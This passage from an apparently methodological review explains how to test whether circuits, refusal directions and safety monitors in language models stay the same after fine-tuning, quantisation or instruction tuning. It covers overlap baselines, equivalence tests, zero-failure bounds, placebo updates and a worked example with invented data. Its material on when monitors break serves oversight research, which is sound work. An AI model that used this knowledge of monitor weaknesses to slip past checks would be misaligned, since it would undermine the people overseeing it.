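In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared only about 54% of their edges, but repeats within a band shared only about 56%. Without the within-band figures in the last column, a researcher might have concluded that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. The gap between bands and repeats was statistically reliable in every model but never exceeded 0.032.

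Across the models, 27 to 79% of a circuit's edges were missing from at least one of the three repeats, and the largest model had the most turnover. Yet a circuit from one repeat kept, on average, 99.0 to 101.7% of its accuracy when tested on the prompts of another.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges found in only one band did something specific to that band by adding them to the core of edges present in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97% as large as the gain on the original band. In the four larger models, the edges present in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance.

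They also copied activations between prompts from different bands, and the four larger models gave the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the layer where copying worked best was usually near the end of the network, where the activation may already hold the answer.

The circuits were only partly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarest bands were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two most common bands were only 72% accurate on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits kept more edges. Circuits for a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, also transferred broadly between bands, but without this asymmetry.

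### How the evaluation can hide missing edges

Most circuit studies use *source-level* evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection from any component that contributes at least one edge. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the edges that the method selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues used both to test the core of edges shared by all five conditions. Its accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

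Those figures apply to the core. The full circuits in the largest model were already about 88% accurate at edge level, so source-level evaluation could not have raised their accuracy by 85 points. Still, a researcher who tests a parent model's circuit in the child model at source level may credit the circuit with effects produced by edges outside it.

### Could the method detect a real difference?

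A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads and using the table depended on the MLPs.

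In those six models, repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. It might miss subtler competition between mechanisms in a pretrained model.

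The main transfer test could also miss small effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage on a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. Band-specific edges did have a small own-band advantage, of 0.016 to 0.029, but Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method because it disappeared when they set the ablated activations to zero.

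That explanation is uncertain. Zero ablation left the larger models close to chance accuracy, so an advantage would have been hard to detect. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros, the advantage in the three largest models was 0.05 to 0.07, but it was not statistically significant. Each edge in a circuit also covers all token positions, so two mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions would look the same.

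### What carries over to checkpoints

All of these comparisons vary the inputs to one model. The instability probably comes from redundancy in the model, so it should also affect comparisons between checkpoints. If either of two routes is sufficient, ACDC can remove one and keep the other, and a slight change in the measurements can reverse the choice. A small weight update could have the same effect as a new set of words. Low overlap between the parent's and child's circuits is therefore evidence of change only if it is clearly below the overlap between repeats in both checkpoints.

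The finding that the circuits did the same job can't be assumed to hold in other models. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so researchers have to test the parent model's circuit in the child and compare it, at edge level, with the child's own circuit. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of Pythia training and found that the algorithms stayed stable even as individual components changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether those changes affected function.

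The circuits should also be the same size. Overlap cannot exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger, so if the child's circuit contains all of the parent's edges plus an equal number of others, the overlap is only 0.5. Using the same ACDC threshold for both checkpoints doesn't guarantee equal sizes, since fine-tuning can change how strongly the output responds to each edge. Both circuits must also be found with the same method, because ACDC and EAP-IG circuits from the same Pythia model overlapped by only 0.28 to 0.60.

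Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running circuit discovery at least three times per condition, or five times for models with a billion or more weights, and keeping the edges that appear in most of the resulting circuits. This takes a lot of compute. Finding their 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

### Moving circuits across instruction tuning

Owusu and colleagues did move circuits between checkpoints. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts estimates towards it. Each of their 100 multiple-choice questions followed a sentence about a slot machine that mentioned a low or a high number. They used EAP-IG to trace the model's preference for the correct option over the one that matched the irrelevant number, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

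At 5% of edges, the base and instruction-tuned circuits overlapped by 0.47 to 0.49. Circuits for low and high numbers within one model overlapped by 0.49 to 0.55. Instruction tuning therefore changed which edges were in the circuit only slightly more than switching between low and high numbers did.

The table gives the faithfulness of these circuits. Random circuits of the same size score about 0. "Other version" means the instruction-tuned model if the base model was tested, and the base model otherwise.

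| Model tested and number in prompt | Own circuit | Other version's circuit, same kind of number | Other version's circuit, opposite kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Qwen instruct, low | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.04 |
| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Llama instruct, low | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| Qwen instruct, high | 1.07 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
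| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama instruct, high | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Owusu and colleagues conclude that small circuits do not always transfer cleanly across instruction tuning. The fall from 0.92 to 0.29 in Qwen is the clearest case. But the instruction-tuned model's circuit for high numbers scored 0.78 in the same test, so that circuit largely works in the base model. In the Llama instruct model, the circuit found for low numbers did worse on its own task than the base model's circuit for high numbers. Some of this variation may come from the discovery process, and without repeating discovery we can't tell how much instruction tuning caused.

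Larger circuits seem to transfer much better. When the researchers averaged faithfulness over all circuit sizes, transferred circuits scored 0.90 to 0.99 and random ones scored 0.25 to 0.33. However, circuits with more than half the model's edges account for half of that average, so it can stay high even when small circuits fail. In the case where Qwen dropped from 0.92 to 0.29, the average dropped only from 0.97 to 0.91.

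### When a shortfall counts as a failed transfer

Rai and colleagues set a minimum drop in faithfulness for a circuit transfer to count as a failure. They compared circuits for variants of one task within a model, such as recalling the first or the eighth item in a list. For each variant, they drew two bootstrap samples from its 200 test prompts, measured the circuit's faithfulness on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The *noise floor* is the difference in faithfulness that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. A transfer fails if another variant's circuit is less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

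The median floor was 5.6 points on a scale where 100 is full faithfulness, and the highest was 21.9. Rai and colleagues excluded one variant with a floor of about 122, because its full and fully corrupted models scored almost the same, which made the denominator nearly zero. Of the 136 pairs of variants they tested, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

Overlap between circuits barely predicted whether they transferred. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that failed both ways. One-way transfer was the most common result, so circuits, like stitched models, need testing in both directions. If transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

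By this standard, Qwen's 63-point shortfall in the anchoring study would probably count as a failure, while Llama instruct's 24-point shortfall is just above the highest floor. These floors are only a rough guide because they come from other tasks. They also come from resampling only the test prompts, with the circuit held fixed. A second circuit found in the *same* checkpoint could fall short by more than the floor, so comparing checkpoints also requires measuring that shortfall.

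A circuit with high faithfulness can still combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran circuit discovery in Llama on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, whereas the circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. A refusal circuit discovered from a mixture of direct requests and jailbreaks could also combine two mechanisms. An auditor should score it separately on each kind of prompt, because the average could look good even if one mechanism had been lost.

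### The same route with a reversed input

Two checkpoints can also share a circuit and use it differently. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model from the same family, classify PowerShell scripts as malicious or benign.

In both Llama and Foundation-Sec, the main route ran from the same attention head in the first layer to a small group of heads in layer 12. Intervening on four of the layer-12 heads removed about 81% of Foundation-Sec's average preference for "malicious" over "benign". The most important layer-12 head was head 28 in Llama and head 15 in Foundation-Sec. Without repeated runs of the discovery procedure to compare against, it is hard to tell how meaningful that shift is.

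The models differed more in how they responded to one input. Fetterman replaced the tokens of a common download command with a neutral average embedding. In Llama, this lowered the malicious score by 1.60 on average, so the command had counted as evidence of malice. In Foundation-Sec, it raised the score by 1.13, so the command had counted against malice. Only 19 pairs of scripts involved this command, but its effect reversed sign, which comparing the heads would not reveal.

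The models also behaved differently. When Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, Foundation-Sec misclassified 19 of 153 and Llama none.

Neither model appears to be derived from the other, although Fetterman describes the route as inherited from Llama. Foundation-Sec came from the Llama 3.1 base model through continued pretraining and its own instruction tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model. A shared route suggests that the base model already had it. Running the same tests on the base model would check this and show which of the two later models reversed the command's effect.

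### The case for a distinct refusal circuit

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* makes the strongest claim that training can change the refusal mechanism itself. It fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. It then patched layers, MLPs and selected attention heads to see which affected refusal.

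In all three model families, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented training. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was an attention head that suppressed refusal (−0.33), while after reasoning-augmented training it was an MLP that promoted refusal (+0.90). In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect evenly over many components, but reasoning-augmented training produced an uneven pattern dominated by MLPs. The difference in components was less clear in Qwen, where MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training.

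The paper concludes that reasoning-augmented training produces a distinct kind of refusal computation. Some of the checks needed to support this are present and others are missing:

| Check | What *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports |
|---|---|
| Same training prompts | 20,000 for both kinds of SFT, but 11,179 for ORPO |
| More than one model family | Three |
| Stability of the component rankings | Bootstrap rank correlations from 0.39 to 0.93 |
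| Repeat training with another random seed | None |
| Circuit overlap compared with chance and with repeats | None |
| One checkpoint's circuit tested in another | None |

The bootstrap results support part of the claim. The most important components had effects reliably different from zero, and their rankings after reasoning-augmented training were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.93 in Gemma and 0.81 in Llama. But in Gemma the rankings were much less stable after SFT (0.45) and ORPO (0.39). As with noisy cosines, this limits how well Gemma's SFT and reasoning-augmented rankings could correlate, to about √(0.45 × 0.93), or 0.65, even if the true rankings were identical. A difference in their top few components is therefore weak evidence that the true rankings differ.

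Agreement across three families partly makes up for the missing seeds, but less than it seems to. If the training method made no difference and chance decided which two of the three directions were closest, the same pair would be closest in all three families one time in nine.

Output format could also explain some of the difference. After reasoning-augmented training, Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers removed that text before classifying the answers as refusals or not. Smaller differences between runs also affected the labels. Between two runs of the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint, the labels for 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

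The models' computations must differ somewhere, because their behaviour differs. Gemma refused 36.0% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts after SFT and 0.8% after reasoning-augmented training. This gap could come from one refusal mechanism with two different thresholds or from two separate mechanisms. To find out which, researchers could train a second SFT model with a new seed in each family, then test each model's most important components in the others. The case for a distinct mechanism would be much stronger if the components worked across the two SFT models but failed between the SFT and reasoning-augmented models in both directions, by more than the noise floor.

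## How much evidence a claim of no change needs

Researchers also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Most studies test for a difference between two checkpoints, with the default assumption that they are the same. A small or noisy study will usually find no significant difference, even if the mechanism has changed.

For example, the refit probe showed no trend while an Olmo model trained on code got worse at recall. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* warns against treating the lack of a trend as proof of constancy, and it compared only five checkpoints. Five scores can come in 120 orders, and only two of these rise or fall at every step, so a decline at every step has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, in a rank-correlation test. If two neighbouring scores swap places, the p-value rises to 0.083 and the decline is no longer significant.

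A second comparison in the same paper shows why the warning matters. In this comparison, which also covers reinforcement learning on code and apparently uses seven checkpoints, the accuracy of a refit probe did fall, from 0.864 to 0.792. A probe frozen at the first checkpoint fell to 0.714. Elsewhere, the paper calls one of its negative results underpowered because the models made only 7 to 12 errors each and the plan had required at least 40.

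### Showing that a change is small enough

No statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. But a researcher can show that a difference is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, *two one-sided tests*. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the largest change that would be tolerable, and starts from the assumption that the true change is at least that large. If Δ is the measured change and SE its standard error, she can reject that assumption when both of these hold:

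(Δ + δ) / SE > t and (δ − Δ) / SE > t

Here t is the 5% critical value, about 1.645 in a large sample. The first test rules out a fall of δ or more, and the second rules out a rise of δ or more. Both tests pass exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ.

Suppose the margin for a frozen probe's AUC is 0.02. A 90% interval for the change from −0.013 to −0.003 shows that the AUC fell, but tolerably. An interval from −0.045 to −0.025 shows an intolerable fall. An interval from −0.050 to +0.010 is inconclusive, although a conventional test would find "no significant difference". An operator who cares only about falls needs only the one-sided test that rules out a fall of 0.02 or more.

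The margin should depend on the decision the test informs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, define it as the smallest difference that would change what someone does. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) instead set a margin of 0.03, twice its tolerance for variation between the best layers, when comparing two kinds of probe. That margin is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether a change of 0.03 would do harm.

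Researchers who can't agree on a margin can report the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For a change Δ between checkpoints, this is |Δ| + 1.645 × SE. If the AUC fell by 0.008 with a standard error of 0.003, the data support any margin above 0.013, which readers can compare with their own tolerance.

Claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Singh also shows that an average can hide changes that cancel out. Two compressed versions of one Qwen model differed in accuracy by 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. A child checkpoint could likewise refuse as many harmful requests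 as its parent while answering some that the parent refused.

The share of items that change, p_d, determines how many items the test needs when both models answer the same ones:

n = p_d × (1.645 + z)² / δ²

Singh uses z = 0.84 for 80% power, which gives 2,730 problems for a margin of two percentage points. With that many problems and a true difference of zero, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of passing, but both pass only 60% of the time. An 80% chance of passing both requires z = 1.28, as in Knopov and Shvai's formula, and about 3,780 problems.

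### When there are no failures

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. This bound comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no failures when the true rate is p, to 5% and solving for p. A child checkpoint that refuses all of 300 harmful requests could therefore still comply with 1% of such requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact requirement for a 1% bound as 299 prompts with no failures.

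A 1% bound may be too loose for deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers sent. At a 1% failure rate, a million harmful requests would produce 10,000 harmful answers. Small benchmarks also provide little evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates that 520 clean results are 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000, so they barely distinguish the two rates.

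The bound also depends on how the testers look for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find zero events to ask how thorough the search was. The same question applies to the test's prompts and automatic judges.

The trials must be independent as well. Answers to the same prompt are not, because they share its topic and difficulty. In one measurement from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 670 rows of data came from only 52 separate units. With no failures, 670 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.4% on the failure rate, but 52 give nearly 6%.

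In Duan's quantisation results, none of the 840 cells had an operational failure, which would give an upper bound of 0.4% on the failure rate if the cells were independent. But the cells came from only seven quantised models. With models as the units, the exact upper bound is 35%, so the data can't rule out that a third of such updates would break at least one monitor.

### Choosing what to measure after seeing the results

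Selecting which layer to report can make an unchanged mechanism appear to have changed. Suppose a probe's true AUC is 0.93 at all 32 layers of the parent, and each estimate has an independent error of about 0.015. The best layer will appear to score about 0.96. If the researcher picks that layer and tests the probe on the child with new prompts, the score will fall to about 0.93 even if the update changed nothing. Selection can also create a false appearance of stability, for example when the researcher reports only the layer with the highest cosine.

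When researchers ablate an SAE feature, they have to choose a token at which to measure the effect, and they may not notice that they are making a choice. They usually take the token where the feature fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE itself. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights with slightly different settings. In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest-firing token was the same in two SAEs for only 13.9% of features. Differences between SAEs accounted for 7.6% of the variance in a feature's apparent effect when the effect was measured at each SAE's own tokens, and about zero when it was measured at the same tokens for all of them. In a Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. Noël had concluded in an earlier draft that causal importance is not a property of the feature, but withdrew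 that conclusion after this test.

The same error could easily occur between checkpoints, since SAEs trained on the parent and the child would also lead to different choices of tokens. The researcher should choose tokens by a rule that favours neither SAE.

A researcher can choose the layer, token and feature on one set of prompts and test them on another. If she has to search on the test data, the null distribution must include the same search, as in the best-of-layers correction for whole representations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* excludes one of its older plots because the layer was chosen for its accuracy on the test data.

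*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) stresses that written plans help because the choices multiply. With 32 layers, three token positions and five kinds of score, a researcher has 480 ways to run one comparison. McCann argues that setting numerical thresholds in advance also prevents researchers from quietly weakening a claim after it fails. Shire and Kim's registered predictions about false alarms are a good example to follow.

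### What counts as one observation

A study that compares one parent checkpoint with one child contains one update, even if it uses 1,000 prompts and five probe seeds. Treating the prompts or seeds as separate updates is *pseudoreplication*. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one network simulation, which are one experimental unit observed a million times.

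Knopov and Shvai separate two sources of variation. If the true score varies between training runs with variance σ², and the choice of test items adds a variance v, then the average over n runs, each tested on its own items, has variance

(σ² + v) / n

Adding prompts reduces v but not σ². In simulations with σ = 0.01, 95% intervals that ignored variation between runs contained the true difference between two training methods only about 53% of the time.

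One example compares two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The average AUCs differed by 0.006, and the margin was 0.01. Given the variation between runs, the test would have shown equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 12 runs per method, though this figure is rough because the variation was estimated from only four runs.

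An operator with one new model to release doesn't need 12 runs, because her question is about that model. Knopov and Shvai note that an interval based only on test items is valid for comparing two fixed models. The number of runs matters when the claim is about a kind of training:

| Claim | What has to be repeated | Is one pair enough? |
|---|---|---|
| This child still uses its parent's refusal direction | Prompts | Yes |
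| This monitor still works on this child | Prompts | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on this dataset preserves refusal | Fine-tuning runs | No |
| DPO preserves refusal better than SFT | Runs of both methods | No |
| Refusal usually survives fine-tuning | Models, datasets and runs | No |

Comparing examples within one run doesn't avoid the problem. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains that all the examples update the same weights, so training on one can affect how the model handles another.

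A few successful runs are also weak evidence against occasional failures. If refusal survives all five fine-tunes tested, the exact upper bound on its failure rate across similar fine-tunes is still 45%.

### Placebo updates

Even a clear change may have little to do with the data the researcher is studying, so she also needs a placebo update.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned two small models in the same way on instructions, Wikipedia articles and computer code. One measure was *stable rank*, which is low when a few directions dominate the change in the weights. In a Qwen model, a low stable rank was not distinctive of instruction tuning. As a fraction of its maximum, it was 0.097 for instructions, 0.093 for Wikipedia and 0.094 for code, compared with 0.436 for random noise.

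A placebo can also keep the data and remove only the signal. Altaf trained one model on real preferences and another on the same pairs with half of them reversed, which left no overall preference to learn. The stable ranks were nearly the same, at 0.053 and 0.055, but the update directions differed somewhat. Two runs on real preferences had a cosine of 0.084 with each other, while the first of them had a cosine of 0.040 with the half-reversed run.

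Adding random noise to the weights is a poor placebo, even if the change is the right size. When Altaf gave a small Qwen3 model noise as large as the real post-training update, its score on mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to about 4%. The real update raised the score to 64.5%, measured in a chat format. A better placebo uses the same optimiser settings and a similar amount of training. The amount can be hard to match exactly. For example, Altaf's code runs used as many tokens as the instruction runs but took fewer than half as many steps.

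The researcher should also check that the child descends from the stated parent. Altaf found that a released OLMo 2 SFT checkpoint had a weight cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, but 0.995 with a checkpoint from another branch of the base model's training. The difference between the SFT checkpoint and the main release still had a stable rank typical of a fine-tuning update, so stable rank alone would not have revealed the mistake.

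### Revalidate by default, or trust until a check fails

A team might revalidate a monitor after every update because fine-tuning often breaks monitors and nobody can reliably predict when. A false finding of stability leaves a broken monitor in place, perhaps for months. A team might instead trust the monitor until a lightweight check fails, because many updates change very little and full revalidation takes labels, compute and staff time. A false finding of change can lead to needless retraining, and if false findings are frequent, the team may start to ignore real ones.

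The better default depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that an update breaks the monitor, m the chance that the cheap check misses the break, and f the chance that the check fails when nothing is wrong. Let C be the cost of full revalidation and L the loss from an undetected break. If the check itself costs almost nothing and revalidation catches every break, trusting the monitor is cheaper when

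p·m·L < C × [1 − p(1 − m) − (1 − p)f]

Suppose a check misses 6% of breaks (m = 0.06) and raises false alarms at a rate of 11% (f = 0.11), as Shire and Kim's check on stored harmless prompts does. Duan's rates of big drops suggest that the probability of a break, p, is 0.02 for quantisation and 0.43 for LoRA fine-tuning. After quantisation, trusting a result of no change is then better than revalidating if an undetected break is less than about 730 times as bad as having to revalidate. After fine-tuning, the threshold is about 21 times.

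These figures combine two kinds of failure, and the result depends heavily on m. Shire and Kim's check counts false alarms, so it could miss a monitor that has stopped detecting harmful requests. If it missed every such break, trusting the monitor after fine-tuning would be the better choice only if a break were less than about twice as bad as the work of revalidating. It therefore seems reasonable to trust a monitor after quantisation if it passes a check on both harmful and harmless prompts, and to revalidate after any fine-tuning if a missed harmful request could be serious.

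### A worked test of the refusal direction

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company fine-tunes its chat model on customer-service conversations. The company has a monitor for harmful requests, and its safety argument relies on the parent model's refusal direction. It wants to know whether the monitor still works on the fine-tuned child, and whether the child's refusal still depends on the same direction.

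Before testing the child, the researchers fix the layer, the token position and the limits for each result. They choose the layer on the parent, using prompts they won't reuse. They extract directions from each half of a prompt set, A and B, and reserve 400 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts for testing. They also train three placebo versions of the parent on general-knowledge questions, with the same settings and number of steps.

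The refusal direction's repeat cosine is 0.92 in the parent and 0.90 in the child. The cosine between the two checkpoints' directions, estimated from opposite halves of the data, is 0.78. Correcting for noise gives 0.78/√(0.92 × 0.90) = 0.86, an angle of 31°. Covariance-matched random directions reach 0.31 at the 95th percentile, and directions from separately shuffled labels reach 0.28. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that the spreads of such controls can differ a good deal, so the researchers judge the result against each null separately. The directions are clearly related but not the same. Ten control directions have corrected cosines of 0.81 to 0.92, so the refusal direction did not rotate unusually far.

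The probe's AUC is 0.960 on the parent. On the child, the frozen probe scores 0.952 and a refit probe scores 0.958. A text-only classifier scores 0.81, so the probes don't rely only on wording. At the old threshold, however, the false alarm rate rises from 1.0% to 4.0%.

**Intervention.** The researchers ablate each direction in both checkpoints and measure refusal of the 400 harmful prompts:

| Ablated direction (invented data) | Refusal in parent | Refusal in child |
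|---|---|---|
| Control direction | 95% | 93% |
| Parent's refusal direction | 10% | 38% |
| Child's refusal direction | 24% | 13% |

The parent's direction removes 55 percentage points of refusal in the child, and the child's own direction removes 80, so the transfer ratio is 0.69. The squared cosine between the two directions predicts a ratio of about 0.73, so the rotation explains most of the shortfall from 1. A second direction extracted from the child with fresh prompts has a ratio of 0.97, so estimation noise explains little of the shortfall.

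Without any intervention, the parent refuses 380 of the 400 harmful prompts and the child refuses 374. The child answers 14 prompts that the parent refused and refuses 8 that the parent answered.

The full results, with 90% intervals, are:

| Measure (invented data) | Limit set in advance | Child | Three placebos | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected cosine | At least 0.95 | 0.86 (0.83 to 0.89) | 0.84 to 0.88 | Changed |
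| Frozen probe, change in AUC | Within 0.02 | −0.008 (−0.013 to −0.003) | −0.010 to −0.004 | Stable |
| Refit probe, change in AUC | Within 0.02 | −0.002 (−0.007 to +0.003) | −0.004 to +0.001 | Stable |
| False alarms at old threshold | At most 2% | 4.0% (3.3% to 4.8%) | 1.3% to 1.9% | Failed |
| Transfer ratio | At least 0.80 | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.74) | 0.66 to 0.74 | Changed |
| Change in refusal rate | Within 3 points | −1.5 (−3.4 to +0.4) | −1.0 to +0.5 | Undecided |

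The interval for the change in the refusal rate extends past −3 points, so it is undecided whether the change is within the margin. If the true fall is 1.5 points, the researchers would need about 1,500 harmful prompts for an 80% chance of showing that it is.

The placebos rotated the direction and reduced the transfer ratio about as much as the customer-service run did, so there is no sign that the customer-service data caused either change. This is weak evidence, because a fourth placebo would fall outside the range of the first three half the time. False alarms rose more in the customer-service run than in any placebo, but the company has only one such run and would have to repeat it before blaming the data.

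"Refusal survived the update" would hide the failed threshold and the weaker effect of the old direction. "The update changed the refusal mechanism" would suggest something more drastic than a rotation that ordinary fine-tuning also produces. The results support a longer statement:

> In this child checkpoint, the parent's probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, and its AUC has fallen by less than 0.02. The probe's alarm threshold no longer works and needs resetting. Refusal still depends strongly on one direction at the tested layer, but that direction has rotated by about 31°. Ablating the parent's direction has about 69% of the effect of ablating the child's own. Placebo fine-tunes caused similar rotation. We have not established whether the refusal rate stayed within three percentage points of the parent's.
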